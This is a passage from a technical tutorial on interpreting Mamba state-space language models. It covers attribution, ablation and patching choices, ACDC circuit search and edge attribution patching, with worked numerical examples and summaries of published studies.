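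Tracing the sum back one step further, to the convolution input u_s, would solve the first of these problems, but the activation function is nonlinear, so its output can't be divided exactly between tokens. For example, if slice 0 supplies 1 in some channel and slice −1 supplies −1, together they give SiLU(0) = 0, but separately they give SiLU(1) + SiLU(−1) ≈ 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025) still apply SiLU to each share separately in *LaTIM* because this gave the smallest error of the approximations they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, the error grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. This is a drawback for IOI in Mamba-370M, where layer 39 of 48 matters most. Pitorro and Treviso also removed the activation function and trained the model further, which reduced the error to zero and lowered a standard translation quality score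 only from 83.4 to 83.3. But the exact method then describes the retrained model, not the original.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) treats both the sigmoid(z) factor in SiLU and the skip branch as weights, so that a single matrix covers the convolution, the activation, the SSM and the skip branch. For any given prompt, the terms then add up exactly to the output. But the weights still depend on the tokens. Removing a token's term from the sum leaves its influence on the weights of other terms, so the result is not the output the model would have produced without that token.

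### Sparse substitutes for whole layers

A researcher can train a more readable network to imitate a layer instead of splitting the layer into its parts. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce one part of a model, with only a few of the transcoder's hidden units, or features, active at a time. In transformers, transcoders usually replace MLPs. Mamba has no separate MLP, so *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (Ruggeri, 2026) trains a transcoder, called a MambaCoder, for each whole layer.

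The nodes of the graph are then features. Two features in different layers have a strong edge if the earlier one is active and the direction it adds to the residual stream matches the direction the later one reads. To follow information between tokens, Ruggeri uses the weights M_(t,s) of the original layer and treats each channel as a separate attention head.

Ruggeri's demonstration uses a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". Given "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 activates strongly. Artificially activating that feature on the short prompt also changed the top prediction to "hungry", which is good evidence that the feature has a causal role. The trace leads back through channel 920 of layer 0 to the word "eat". This path is easier to interpret than any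 edge between whole layers, but it is a single example in a very small model.

The method treats the convolution as scaling. For each channel and token, Ruggeri divides the value after the convolution by the value before it and multiplies the trace by this ratio. Suppose a channel holds 4 at token 5 and 0.1 at token 6, and the filter weights the previous token by 0.5 and the current one by 0. The value at token 6 after the convolution is 2, all of it from token 5. The ratio at token 6 is 2 / 0.1 = 20, so the trace assigns the credit, multiplied by 20, to token 6 and none to token 5.

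Ruggeri calls this a crude approximation and justifies it by arguing that the SSM does most of the mixing between tokens. For tasks like induction, where the convolution acts as a previous-token head, that assumption fails at the step a circuit needs to explain.

The substitute has a similar limitation. A MambaCoder takes the residual stream at one token and predicts what the layer adds to it, including any information the layer brought from earlier tokens. It can learn to predict such information but does not receive it. Ruggeri considers this a minor issue because most information moves between tokens before the last layer. The approach also requires training a network for every layer, and the circuit omits any part of a layer's behaviour that the substitute fails to reproduce.

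Using channels as nodes would avoid the training, but the graph would still be very large. Mamba-370M has 98,304 channels, and connecting each one to every channel in later layers would take about 4.7 billion edges. Mamba-2 allows coarser nodes because it groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one step size. The Mamba-2 models that *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* examines have between 24 and 80 heads per layer.

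That study silenced the units that respond most to the marker at the start of a text. In the first version of Mamba, the selected channels carried much of the effect. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, silencing the selected heads did great damage, but so did silencing a second set that shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first. A search that uses Mamba-2's heads as nodes could therefore return one set of heads and miss a nearly separate set that matters just as much.

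## Decide what to replace in a recurrent model

A circuit search deletes an edge by replacing the value that the earlier node passes to the later one. In a Mamba layer, the replacement value can enter the hidden state and reach every later token, so researchers have to decide where to make the replacement as well as what value to use.

### Zeros, averages and values from another prompt

Early circuit work replaced an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that both methods can produce activations unlike any the model computes on its own. They mostly use resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on the corrupted prompt.

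Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its outputs all lie on a ring around the point (5, 5). Zero is far from the ring, and the average falls in its empty middle. The later layers never received either value during training, so their response is arbitrary. If replacing the output with its average happens to raise the model's answer, the error grows on prompts where the answer was already too high, and the component looks useful. The same ablation reduces the error where the answer was too low, which makes the component look harmful, though it may play no part in the task.

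Replacing a component's output with zeros can also make an important component look unimportant. Developers train some models with dropout, which switches parts off at random, so a model may have a backup component that takes over when the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component then barely changes the answer. Replacing its output with the value for another name instead gives the later layers wrong information and changes the answer, which shows that they rely on the component.

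Zero ablation is still useful for testing whether the model can do without a layer, and it needs no second prompt. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed layers from Mamba-370M one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least. They could remove about half of the 48 layers with little effect, and GPT-2 Small was similarly robust.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tests circuits in Mamba by copying in their activations from a reference prompt to see whether the output changes accordingly, and by setting their activations to zero to see how far performance drops. Its best circuits scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, and it concludes that several circuits cooperate. Any necessity score based on zeroing includes damage caused by the zeros themselves.

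Resampling avoids impossible individual values, but it can still combine values in ways that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two channels fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

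Grant and colleagues also measured this kind of shift in real models for three common intervention methods. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate a pathway the model never uses on ordinary prompts, and then a patch may produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four transformers. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt but could fire when an intervention produced unusual activations. Interventions trained by gradient descent tended to use them. On a pronoun task, for three of the four kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of these interventions' successes ran through the hidden pathways.

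Plain patching did much better. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their usual range after each patch and checked whether the answer stayed the same. When a patch copied a whole vector from another prompt, 0.0% of the successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons.

That result is reassuring about resampling, but the check missed most wrong-mechanism successes when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% when single neurons left their range. The check also covered only feed-forward neurons at the last token of a transformer, so it remains untested on Mamba's recurrent state. Patches inside a Mamba layer can easily produce unusual combinations, as a three-token example shows.

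### One replacement among three tokens

A layer's hidden state is empty before the first token. Writing out the recurrence for three tokens gives:

h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

These are the first cases of the general sum for h_t, which *ITNet* (2026) derives the same way. Token t multiplies the older state by the decay A_t, then adds B_t x_t.

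In this example, the state is a single number. On the clean prompt, the three writes are 10, 2 and 1, and A_2 and A_3 are both 0.9. The corrupted prompt changes the first token, and earlier layers carry some of the difference to the second token. In the corrupted run, the first write is 2, the second is 5, and A_2 is 0.5. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces one quantity in the clean run and lets the layer compute the rest.

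| Replaced in the clean run | h_2 | h_3 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11 | 10.9 |
| SSM input x_2 | 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10 | 10.0 |
| only the write B_2 x_2 | 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 14 | 13.6 |
| only the decay A_2 | 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 | 7.3 |
| hidden state h_2 | 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 6 | 6.4 |
| layer contribution at token 2 | 11 | 10.9 |

**Replacing x_2** changes both what token 2 writes to the state and how much of its earlier state the layer keeps, because the layer computes A_2 and B_2 from x_2. The weight of token 1 in h_3 falls from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Token 1 therefore contributes 4.5 instead of 8.1, while token 2 contributes 4.5 instead of 1.8. These changes mostly cancel, so h_3 only falls from 10.9 to 10.0. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that token 2 hardly matters, although the replacement cut token 1's contribution by almost half.

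**Replacing only the write** leaves the decay unchanged, so it isolates the effect of what token 2 stores. However, the patched token then writes 5 and keeps 90% of the old state, a combination that occurs in neither run. Replacing only A_2 has the same drawback.

**Replacing h_2** changes everything the state has accumulated through token 2, including information from token 1. It doesn't affect the convolution, which still mixes the clean u_2 and u_1 into x_3, so clean information about the first two tokens can re-enter the state at token 3. This matters most when a layer stores a token one position late, as layer 39 of Mamba-370M does with names. If the name is token 2, h_2 doesn't contain it yet, so the researcher has to replace h_3 to detect its effect.

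**Replacing the layer contribution** at token 2 changes what later layers read there but leaves the layer's own state intact, so the layer still has the clean history at token 3. The contribution at token 3 combines the stored writes, the decays, the readout C_3 and the skip branch, so replacing it can't show which of them mattered. Every edge between whole layers in the Mamba-370M graph carries this combined vector, so the edge scores can't separate these parts either.

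Replacing the convolution input u_2 affects the layer most widely, because it changes the writes and decays at every token the filter reaches.

### When separate effects add up

If the decays keep their clean values, the effects of different writes add exactly. Changing the first write from 10 to 2 lowers h_3 by 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, regardless of the write at token 2. If the B and C coefficients are also fixed, the SSM's output is linear in all its inputs. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) therefore describes the SSM as a linear operator whose matrix depends on the input.

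The effects no longer add up once the layer recomputes that matrix. When x_2 is corrupted, A_2 is 0.5, and the same change to the first write lowers h_3 by only 0.45 × 8 = 3.6. The effect of token 1 therefore depends on the value of token 2. A single token's effect is also not proportional to its input, because the write Δ_t (W_B x_t) x_t contains x_t twice. Doubling x_t quadruples the write even if the step size Δ_t stays fixed.

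In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study this kind of dependence in transformers. They compare copying a corrupted activation into the clean run with copying a clean activation into the corrupted run. The two measurements differ by an interaction term, which reflects how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. The term is zero when everything after the component is linear apart from a constant. Otherwise, its upper bound grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations.

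The difference can be large. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring one of the heads that copy the answer in IOI raised the logit difference by 2.575 in the corrupted run, while corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294.

Closely matched prompts reduce the problem. When the corruption swapped names in the IOI sentence, the two ways of patching ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost the same (rank correlation 0.919). The correlation was only 0.509 when the corrupted sentence had three unrelated names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso change a single name, which should keep interactions fairly small, though nobody has measured them in Mamba.

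Scores for individual components can also fail to predict the effect of removing many components during a search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit lowered it more, by about 4.75, because the remaining heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name.

### Corrupting everything a layer moves between tokens

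To test whether a layer has to move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replace the layer's convolution inputs with corrupted values at every position. This also corrupts the SSM's inputs, while the skip branch stays clean.

They call this removing cross-talk, but give two reasons why the name is too strong. First, like any patch from a corrupted prompt, it removes only what differs between the two prompts, so the layer can still carry the fact that two of the names occur twice. Second, another layer can move the information. If layer 10 has already copied a name to the last token, corrupting the convolution inputs of layer 20 doesn't remove that copy from the residual stream, and layer 20 can still read it through its skip branch.

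The method can also remove too much, because the corrupted inputs at every position include the token's own. The layer therefore loses any processing that its convolution and SSM do on that token alone, and a drop in accuracy may come from this loss rather than from losing information from earlier positions.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use the method to search for sets of layers. They corrupt the convolution inputs of all layers, then restore one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that raises accuracy most, until accuracy reaches about 90%. They run this search separately for each pairing of a template with a corruption. Layer 0 appears in only 18% of the resulting sets, although corrupting its input at single tokens had one of the two largest effects in the model. Together, the two experiments suggest that most of what layer 0 does for the task happens within positions.

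### What carried over from transformers

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied several transformer methods to Mamba-2.8B and compared the results with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size. They used facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played, and corrupted a prompt by replacing the subject with another, such as Pelé. They then copied clean activations into the corrupted run, the opposite direction from Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this restored.

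Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream by patching helped at two places: the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and the last prompt token in the later layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in GPT models.

Mamba resembled a transformer less closely inside its layers. Sharma and colleagues restored the SSM output, the skip branch or the whole layer contribution in windows of ten layers. The SSM outputs had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, much like attention outputs in a transformer. No part of a Mamba layer behaved like a transformer's MLP outputs, which matter at the subject and not at the end. The skip branch came closest, but its effects were very weak.

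They then blocked individual paths by restoring the clean residual stream at one layer and token while holding one part of the layers at its corrupted values for that token. At the subject's last token, up to about layer 27, blocking the skip branch or the SSM output each removed much of the benefit of restoring, and blocking the whole layer contribution removed the most. The larger effect of the whole-layer block is partly expected, since it also blocks the other two. Still, factual recall divides less cleanly between the parts of a Mamba layer than between attention and MLPs in a transformer.

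Attention knockout was the hardest to transfer. In a transformer, researchers can stop information from moving from one token to another by setting a single attention score to minus infinity. Sharma and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent, subtracting the earlier token's term from the SSM output at the later token. Mamba-2.8B could often still use the earlier token in copying and factual recall, because the convolution's copies of that token remained. Researchers can't subtract those copies exactly because of the activation function.

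They settled for a blunter method and replaced the convolution input at the earlier token with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks the token's path to all later tokens in that layer. When they did this over windows of ten layers, blocking the words that state the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48.

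Because every later token loses the information, Sharma and colleagues make no strong claim about the role of the last token. The average also has the general faults of mean ablation, and in Mamba it sets the step size at the ablated token to whatever the average input produces, so that token may erase more or less of the earlier text than the real one would.

Endy and colleagues later argued that cutting single pairs of tokens is feasible after all. A drop in probability after a cut is evidence that the later token used the earlier one, but the lack of a drop is weak evidence that it didn't, because the cuts leave the convolution's copies in place.

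### Write or step size

*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives evidence on whether the write or the step size makes a layer use its state differently from one text to the next.

The 16 state numbers of a channel never mix, so the channel's output is an exact sum of their 16 contributions and a term that bypasses the state. Bhattacharya can therefore calculate the exact output error from dropping any of the state numbers. Bhattacharya compares keeping a fixed set of 8, which carried the most signal on other text, with keeping 8 chosen for each passage of 1,024 tokens. The per-passage error divided by the fixed-set error is near 1 if the same state numbers matter everywhere, and it falls as their use shifts with the text. In the most affected layer of each model, this ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed set had about twice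 the error.

Bhattacharya then held one input-dependent quantity at a time at its average and measured the ratio again.

| Held at its average | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| W_B x_t, which sets where the token writes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| W_C x_t, which sets what the token reads | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| step size Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

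The Mamba-130M column gives the median for the four layers where the shift is strongest, and the Mamba-2 columns give the median for all layers. Fixing where tokens write removes most of the shift, while fixing the step size removes almost none. Based on the equations, this is probably because all 16 state numbers in a channel share one step size, so a larger Δ_t strengthens every write in the channel equally. Δ_t can affect the state numbers differently only through their different decay rates.

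Holding a quantity at its average is a mean ablation, so the ratio might have risen only because the size of the layer's output had changed. Bhattacharya rescaled the total output to match the original, and the ratio changed only from 0.964 to 0.968.

The result only covers which state numbers a layer uses, so forgetting could still matter. In the three-token example, lowering A_2 from 0.9 to 0.5 erases much of token 1, and the same erasure could happen in all 16 state numbers without changing which matter most. The choice between replacing x_2 and replacing only its write is therefore still important for a task like IOI, where the model has to retain names across a dozen or more tokens.

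Use shifted most for the slow-fading state numbers, the same kind that carried the subject in Endy and colleagues' factual sentences. The error calculation is exact only for the first version of Mamba and models with the same SSM, such as Falcon-Mamba. Mamba-2 mixes the contributions by normalising its output after the SSM.

### Which replacement answers which question

| Question | What to replace | Main limitation |
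|---|---|---|
| Can the model do without this layer? | the layer contribution at every token, with zeros | later layers may react to the zeros themselves |
| Does the layer pass on task information at token t? | the layer contribution at t, with its corrupted value | doesn't separate state, readout and skip branch |
| Does the layer's convolution or SSM use what token t holds? | convolution input u_t | changes writes and decays at several tokens |
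| Does the information come from this token or the one before? | one convolution slice at t | doesn't show what the SSM does with it |
| What does the layer store at token t? | the write B_t x_t | pairs a corrupted write with a clean decay |
| Does token t make the layer forget? | the decay A_t | pairs a corrupted decay with a clean write |
| Does the state hold the needed information by token t? | hidden state h_t | the convolution still supplies clean recent tokens |
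| Must this layer move task information between tokens? | convolution inputs at every token | misses flow common to both prompts |

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made most of these replacements in Mamba-370M, but they did not patch the write and the decay separately. So their IOI results can't show whether a corrupted name changes the answer through what it adds to the state or what it erases.

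## Search the graph edge by edge with ACDC

Once researchers have a graph, a score and a corrupted value for every edge, ACDC can remove the edges one at a time, running the model again after each removal to measure its effect.

### The algorithm

Conmy and colleagues begin with the whole graph as the circuit. One run on the corrupted prompts stores the value that each edge will carry if the search deletes it. The search then works backwards from the output:

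1. Start at the output node.
2. Choose one edge into this node and replace its value with the corrupted one. All earlier deletions stay in place.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts and compute the score.
4. If the score has worsened by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good, so that it carries its corrupted value in every later run. Otherwise put the edge back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the node's other incoming edges. Then move to an earlier node, and visit each node only after all the nodes that read from it.

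The search tests each edge once. It runs backwards, so by the time it reaches a node, it has tested every edge that leaves that node. If it deleted them all, the node's inputs can't affect the answer, so it deletes all of the node's incoming edges too.

Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit as their score, and delete an edge if the divergence rises by less than the threshold. With a score that is higher for better circuits, such as the normalised logit difference, the rule is to delete the edge if

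score of the current circuit − score without the edge < threshold.

In the best-known result, from 2023, ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 Small for the "1517 to 15" task, and these covered all five types of component in the circuit researchers had found by hand. That run used a difference in probabilities as its score and a threshold of about 0.016, which was a favourable setting. Over a range of thresholds, the same score recovered the circuit found by hand slightly worse than chance (0.461 against 0.5), while KL divergence reached 0.853.

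### A search by hand

Take a model with two layers. Its graph has four nodes (the embedding, layer 0, layer 1 and the output) and six edges. The score is the normalised logit difference, the threshold is 0.05, and the effects are invented:

- Layer 1 adds 1.01 to the score if it receives the name from the embedding, from layer 0 or from both.
- Layer 0 adds 0.02 through its own edge to the output, if it has received the name from the embedding.
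- The embedding's edge to the output lowers the score by 0.03.

The full model therefore scores 1.01 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 1.00.

| Test | Edge | Score before | Score without it | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 1 to output | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.01 | keep |
| 2 | layer 0 to output | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | delete |
| 3 | embedding to output | 0.98 | 1.01 | −0.03 | delete |
| 4 | layer 0 to layer 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 | delete |
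| 5 | embedding to layer 1 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | keep |
| 6 | embedding to layer 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 | delete |

The circuit that remains runs from the embedding to layer 1 to the output. Layer 0 seems to play no part.

In test 4, the edge from layer 0 to layer 1 looked useless only because the embedding was supplying the same name. If the search tests the edge from the embedding to layer 1 first, that edge looks useless and the search removes it. The name can then reach layer 1 only through layer 0, so the search keeps the edges from the embedding to layer 0 and from layer 0 to layer 1. The circuit now includes layer 0 and has three edges, with the same score of 1.01.

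Testing edges one after another does prevent the worse mistake of measuring each edge in the full model and then removing all the weak ones together. That would delete both routes, and the score would fall to 0.

### What the threshold does

A lower threshold keeps more edges. At 0.01 instead of 0.05, the first search above would also keep layer 0's edge to the output, and with it the edge from the embedding to layer 0.

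Conmy and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small transformer that completes Python documentation, whose graph has 1,377 edges. With a threshold of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges, and the circuit's KL divergence from the model was 0.33. With a threshold of 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2.

The threshold limits the loss from each deletion, but these losses add up. Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0006 for Pythia-160M, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.28, more than 400 times the threshold. Researchers therefore can't tell from a threshold how good the final circuit will be, and have to try several. Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.000001 and 0.01 for each of their five transformers and looked for a good balance between size and divergence. Moving one step up or down from the chosen value changed the circuit's size by a factor of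 two to three.

You also can't reuse a threshold from one score for another. On the normalised logit difference, 0.05 means a twentieth of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but KL divergence has no such fixed scale.

### Why the order of visits matters

The algorithm does not specify which of a node's incoming edges to test first. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered attention head to the lowest. On an induction task, they got better results by reversing the order of the heads, even though head numbering is arbitrary.

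The order would not matter if the effects of edges simply added up, since each edge would then cost the same whenever the search tested it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work out when this fails for two edges into the same node. Let Δ1 and Δ2 be the changes that the two replacements make to the node's input, and let Q be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that input. For small changes,

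effect of both − sum of the separate effects ≈ Δ1ᵀ Q Δ2.

Q is zero if the score is a linear function of the node's input. In a Mamba layer, the score generally isn't linear, because the layer multiplies quantities that it computes from the same input.

The order in which the search tests edges can change which ones it keeps, as the skip branch shows. In the earlier one-channel example, corrupting the SSM output raised the product by 1 and corrupting the skip value raised it by 2, but corrupting both raised it by 4. Suppose that the score falls by as much as the product rises and that the threshold is 2.5. If the search tests the SSM output first, it deletes that edge because the score falls by only 1. Deleting the skip edge would then lower the score by another 3, so that edge stays. If the search tests the skip edge first, each deletion lowers the score by 2, so it deletes both edges.

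Duplicate routes, like the two paths into layer 1 above, cause the same trouble. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and ACDC deleted the head it tested first and kept the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate. It shows that copying corrupted values into the clean run, as ACDC does, finds every input that must be present but not every input that can substitute for another. Copying clean values into the corrupted run finds all the substitutes but not all the required inputs. The paper proposes searching in both directions and comparing the two circuits.

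A precaution that takes less compute is to repeat the search. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes a set of components in eight random orders and returns the smallest result. Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times on fresh prompts and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. The smallest circuit leaves out backup routes, while a majority vote can drop both of two interchangeable edges if each appears in fewer than half of the runs.

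Real models may offer many such choices. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a different search method that penalises overlap with circuits already found. In GPT-2 it returned two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Both circuits got every test sentence right. If a single ACDC run leaves out an edge, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

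### What the search costs

Each test needs a run of the model over the prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts two runs per edge, one with the edge replaced and one without, but a program that stores the current score needs only one new run.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, because n nodes with one edge between each pair have n(n − 1)/2 edges. GPT-2 XL has about eight times as many attention heads as GPT-2 Small (1,200 versus 144) and about 69 times as many edges (2,235,025 versus 32,491). Each run also takes longer in the larger model.

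Wu and Barez timed the search for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. ACDC took about five hours on one A100 GPU, while edge attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients, took less than 10 seconds. Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of processor time in experiments that produced 75 circuits.

They used ACDC anyway because its circuits worked better. In their models larger than Pythia-160M, these circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy on the copying task, while circuits of the same size from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients kept 2 to 15%. They point out that ranking edges one by one can return edges that don't connect into a working path.

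For Mamba-370M, the number of tests depends on how finely researchers divide the graph. The graph of whole layers, with separate edges for the parts of each layer, needs at most 1,465 tests, less than a twentieth of the number for GPT-2 Small. Splitting the edges between whole layers by token position instead takes 24,500 tests for a 20-token prompt, making the search about as long as in GPT-2 Small.

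### The run on Mamba-370M

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to prune the graph of whole layers to their 85% accuracy target. They then added the edges for each layer's convolution slices, SSM and skip branch, and ran ACDC without token positions at a threshold of 0.0001.

The resulting circuit had a mean normalised logit difference of 0.84 and was right on 88% of held-out prompts. Accuracy therefore rose by up to three points although the second stage only deleted edges. This can happen because, as in Test 3 of the worked example, an edge whose removal raises the score has a negative loss, so ACDC deletes it whatever the threshold. A high threshold would also remove many slightly useful edges, and their losses could outweigh the gains. At 0.0001, ACDC deletes a useful edge only if it contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the gap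 between the clean and corrupted runs. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of the edges they removed had been hurting performance.

Higher accuracy doesn't make the circuit a better description of the model. An edge can be harmful in the pruned graph, where many layers receive corrupted values, but harmless or useful in the full model. The search also removes edges that work against the right answer in the full model, a known weakness of using the logit difference as the score.

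Given the threshold, most of the gap between 0.84 and 1 probably comes from the first stage. Even if ACDC had deleted all 1,465 possible edges at a loss of just under 0.0001 each, the score on the search prompts would have fallen by less than 0.15, and the pruned graph had fewer than 1,465 edges.

For each layer, the run listed the parts that the circuit still needed and how much the score dropped when each one was replaced. The result for layer 39 agreed with a separate patching test, which found that the convolution moves names one position forward. The edge for slice −1 can show that the layer depends on the previous token, but not that this token is a name, because the edge covers the whole prompt. The evidence for that comes from the separate test. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe the results for the other layers only as a hint at which parts each one uses.

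Syed and colleagues recommended running attribution first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, after this recovered the Python documentation circuit better than attribution alone. In Mamba-370M, the main reason to follow their advice is that the parts of a layer affect each other. ACDC measures each replacement by running the model with the earlier deletions in place, so its scores include these interactions, although they still depend on the order of the tests. Speed was a minor reason, since ACDC could have handled all 1,465 edges.

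The first stage can also make mistakes that the second can't repair, because ACDC never restores an edge. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that edge attribution patching can miss important interactions between components because it relies on a linear approximation. If edge attribution patching had dropped one of two edges that only work together, the other would have looked useless in the within-layer search. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso would still prefer to replace ACDC by scoring the parts of each layer with gradients too, but they leave that to future work.

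## Score all edges at once with edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a new run of the model for each edge, or 24,500 runs for the positional graph of a 20-token prompt in Mamba-370M. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect on the score from a few runs, using gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when an activation changes slightly.

### From one patch to a gradient

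Suppose a search replaces the value e that an edge carries on the clean prompt with its corrupted value e′. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the score as a straight line around the clean value:

score with e′ ≈ score with e + (e′ − e) · ∂score/∂e

The dot multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The last term is the edge's attribution score, which estimates how much the patch changes the model's score.

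For an edge from layer i to layer j, e is layer i's contribution. Layer j's input is a sum in which that contribution is one term, so a small change to the term has the same effect as the same change to the whole input. All the edges into layer j can therefore share one gradient, the one at its input:

attr(i → j) = (corrupted output_i − output_i) · ∇input_j

Syed and colleagues use this fact to compute every gradient in a single backward pass, as in training. Scoring the 1,225 edges of Mamba-370M takes only 49 differences (for the embedding and 48 layers) and 49 gradients (at the 48 layer inputs and the output).

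For example, if the residual stream had two dimensions, corruption changed layer i's contribution by (0.4, −0.2), and the gradient at layer j's input were (−1, 0.5), the attribution score would be (0.4 × −1) + (−0.2 × 0.5) = −0.5. Patching this edge should lower the normalised logit difference by about 0.5, so the edge supports the right answer. A positive score would mean the edge pushes the model away from the right answer.

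Replacing patches with gradients predates EAP. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda applied the method to single activations and estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. A Mamba edge carries the contribution of a whole layer, which falls between the two.

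### The steps for Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso apply the method to whole layers:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompts, and store the embedding and every layer contribution.
2. Attach code to each layer's input that records the gradient there during the backward pass.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts with every edge patched.
4. Compute the normalised logit difference and run the backward pass from it.
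5. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's contribution by the gradient at the receiver's input. Add up the products over the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream and over all tokens, then average over the prompts.

*Edge Attribution Patching* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) does step 3 differently. Its derivation takes the gradient at the clean value, and its code runs the unpatched model on the clean prompts before the backward pass. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patch every edge, so each Mamba layer reads exactly its corrupted input and their gradient is that of the corrupted run. Nanda also takes the gradient on the corrupted run.

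The choice of run matters when edges interact, as the direction of patching does in ACDC. Two edges that can substitute for each other may both score near zero in the clean run and high in the corrupted run. Two edges that only work together show the opposite pattern.

Patching every edge can also zero the gradient at every layer's input. The patch subtracts layer i's output from a stream that already contains it, and the two terms cancel if the backward pass follows both. The code therefore has to treat the subtracted output as a constant.

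The choice of score can also make the gradient vanish. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model runs unpatched, so its gradient there is zero and so is every attribution score. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using task scores such as the logit difference. The normalised logit difference doesn't have this problem at either end of its scale.

### Where the straight line fails

A sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it is almost flat at both extremes. A gate is saturated when its input falls in one of these flat regions. If corruption moves a sigmoid's input from 6 to −6, its output falls by 0.995, from almost fully open to almost closed. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimates the change as 0.0025 × (−12) = −0.03, which makes the edge that closed the gate look irrelevant.

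The table compares four changes of this kind. The last column averages the gradient over five evenly spaced points from the clean value to the corrupted one, including both ends.

| Function and change | True change | Gradient at clean end | Gradient at corrupted end | Five-point average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, input 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.83 |
| SiLU, input 6 to −6 | −6.0 | −12.1 | +0.15 | −6.0 |
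| decay exp(−Δ), Δ from 0.1 to 5 | −0.90 | −4.43 | −0.03 | −1.25 |
| product, 2 × 1 to 3 × 2 | +4 | +3 | +5 | +4 |

All but the plain sigmoid occur in a Mamba layer. Phylliida, in *Mamba Lens*, the software library that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used, documents each operation in code, and the risky ones are these:

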